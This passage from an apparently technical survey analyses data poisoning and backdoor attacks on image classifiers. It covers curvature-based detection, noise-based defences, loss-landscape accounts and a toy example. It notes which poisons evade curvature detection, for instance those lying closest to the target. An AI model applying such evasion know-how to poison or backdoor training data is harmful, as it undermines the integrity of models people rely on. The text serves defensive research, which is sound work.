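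For one of these tests, they added a small cross to the corner of 10% of the training images of digits other than 0 and labelled those images "0". The poisoned model's test accuracy was 87.75%, compared with 88.24% for a clean model, and adding the cross changed 79.8% of the predictions that both models got right without it. The cross was clearly visible in the direction of sharpest input curvature. Removing that direction from the images weakened the backdoor with little loss of accuracy.

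Input curvature can also miss an attack. When Granziol and Flynn reduced the share of poisons in CIFAR-10, the trigger stopped showing up in the input curvature well before the backdoor stopped working. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, a 2026 follow-up, explains this with a kernel model in which several poisons lie close together at a point $p$ and dominate the change in the score at a test input $x$. That change, $\Delta f$, follows the same rule as for repeated copies of a poison in a kernel model with noisy labels.

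For the common kernel $\exp(-\|x-p\|^2/2\ell^2)$, the main contribution of the poisons to the input curvature at $x$ is

$$\frac{\|x-p\|^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2 .$$

With $\ell=1$, poisons that change the score by 2 contribute a curvature of 4 at a distance of 1 from the test input, but only 0.04 at a distance of 0.1. As the poisons approach the test input, the attack still works, but its effect on input curvature approaches zero.

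Both studies concern backdoors with wrong labels, so only some of their results apply to a single unaltered target. The argument about weight curvature in linear regression applies because it doesn't involve a trigger. The kernel formula also applies to mislabelled near-copies of a target, because it only requires the test input to be close to a group of poisons. It suggests that the closest copies would be the hardest to detect through input curvature.

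The successful detections are less likely to carry over to clean-label poisons. They rely on a trigger that adds the same pattern to many images, which makes the model sensitive to one direction. Clean-label poisons needn't share a visible pattern, and the target carries no trigger. Granziol and Flynn note that they studied only poisons with a common signal and that their theory doesn't extend to deep networks.

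### Sharp regions and narrow basins

Two other accounts try to explain poisoning through the shape of the loss. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) argue that effective poisons create small regions of high training loss in the space of input images, not in the space of weights. Small pixel changes can match the target's gradient only where the loss changes sharply around the image. The loss is high at such a point, and the network learns the attacker's changes as training reduces that loss.

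Their defence adds two kinds of noise to every training image. One is the largest change they can find, within a fixed limit, that leaves the network's prediction for the image nearly the same. The other is random noise that changes at every step. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 75% to 0% in 20 attacks, while test accuracy fell from 93.50% to 91.52%. It also reduced the success rate of MetaPoison from 45% to 20%.

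The defence worked less well when only the last layer was trained. It reduced the success rate from 100% to 35% for Bullseye Polytope and to 30% for feature collision, and accuracy fell from about 92% to 79%.

These results show that gradient matching depends on precise pixel changes. But the noise also changes the poisons' gradients, so the results don't establish that high loss around the poisons causes the error. Liu and colleagues explain that a slight disturbance greatly changes the poisons' gradients and makes the poisons ineffective.

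A region of high loss also doesn't explain why one particular target changes class. An attacker could alter a photo of a dog in many ways that raise its loss, and most would be unrelated to a chosen photo of a bird. Liu and colleagues attribute the connection to the match between the poisons' gradients and the target's. A useful control would be to train on images with equally high loss but no such match. If the target kept its correct class, high loss alone would not be enough to change it.

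The other account comes from *Stochastic global optimization of continuous functions via random walks on Grassmannians* (Gupta, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that many poisoning attacks create a narrow basin, a small region of weight space where the training loss is unusually low because the model overfits a few corrupted examples. The paper proposes an optimiser that repeatedly picks a random low-dimensional slice through the current weights and searches it for the lowest loss. This method would be unlikely to find a very narrow basin.

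The paper proposes the method but does not test it against poisoning. It tests the optimiser on a physics problem, arranging charged points on a sphere. It also states that the method gives no general protection, since an attacker might create a broad region of low loss instead.

Two things suggest that targeted poisoning doesn't usually work through a narrow, deep basin. The poisons make up a small share of the data, so fitting them can lower the training loss by at most that share times their initial average loss. If they make up 0.05% of the data, as in the ImageNet attacks, and the model initially gives their labels a probability of only 1%, the reduction is at most 0.0023. Ordinary training also reaches the wrong prediction easily, often from every random start that Xu and colleagues tried. This doesn't rule out the proposed defence, because a region could be hard to find by random search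 but easy to reach by following gradients.

Even if the basin existed, its shape would not determine which target the model misclassifies. The training loss depends only on the weights and the training examples, so its shape is the same whichever input the attacker chose. Finding out how the model classifies the target requires running the trained model on it.

### What an explanation has to add

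In the three-dimensional example, it is possible to change the target's class in several ways while the final training loss stays at zero.

| Change to the example | Final training loss | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.975 |
| The poison has the label +1 | 0 | 0.994 |
| The model multiplies the third coordinate by 20 | 0 | 0.379 |
| Training starts from (0, 0, −16) | 0 | 0.6 |

Relabelling the poison changes the data. Multiplying the third coordinate changes the similarity that the model computes between the poison and the target, because the coordinate that separates them now counts for much more. Starting training from a different point changes its path. Any one of these changes is enough to restore the correct prediction, so an explanation has to include the data, the similarity and the path.

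In a deep network they are harder to separate, because the similarity between a poison and the target changes during training, and the poisons themselves cause some of that change. Explaining why the network misclassifies a particular target therefore requires tracking that similarity throughout training and comparing the effect of the poisons with that of the clean images that support the correct label.
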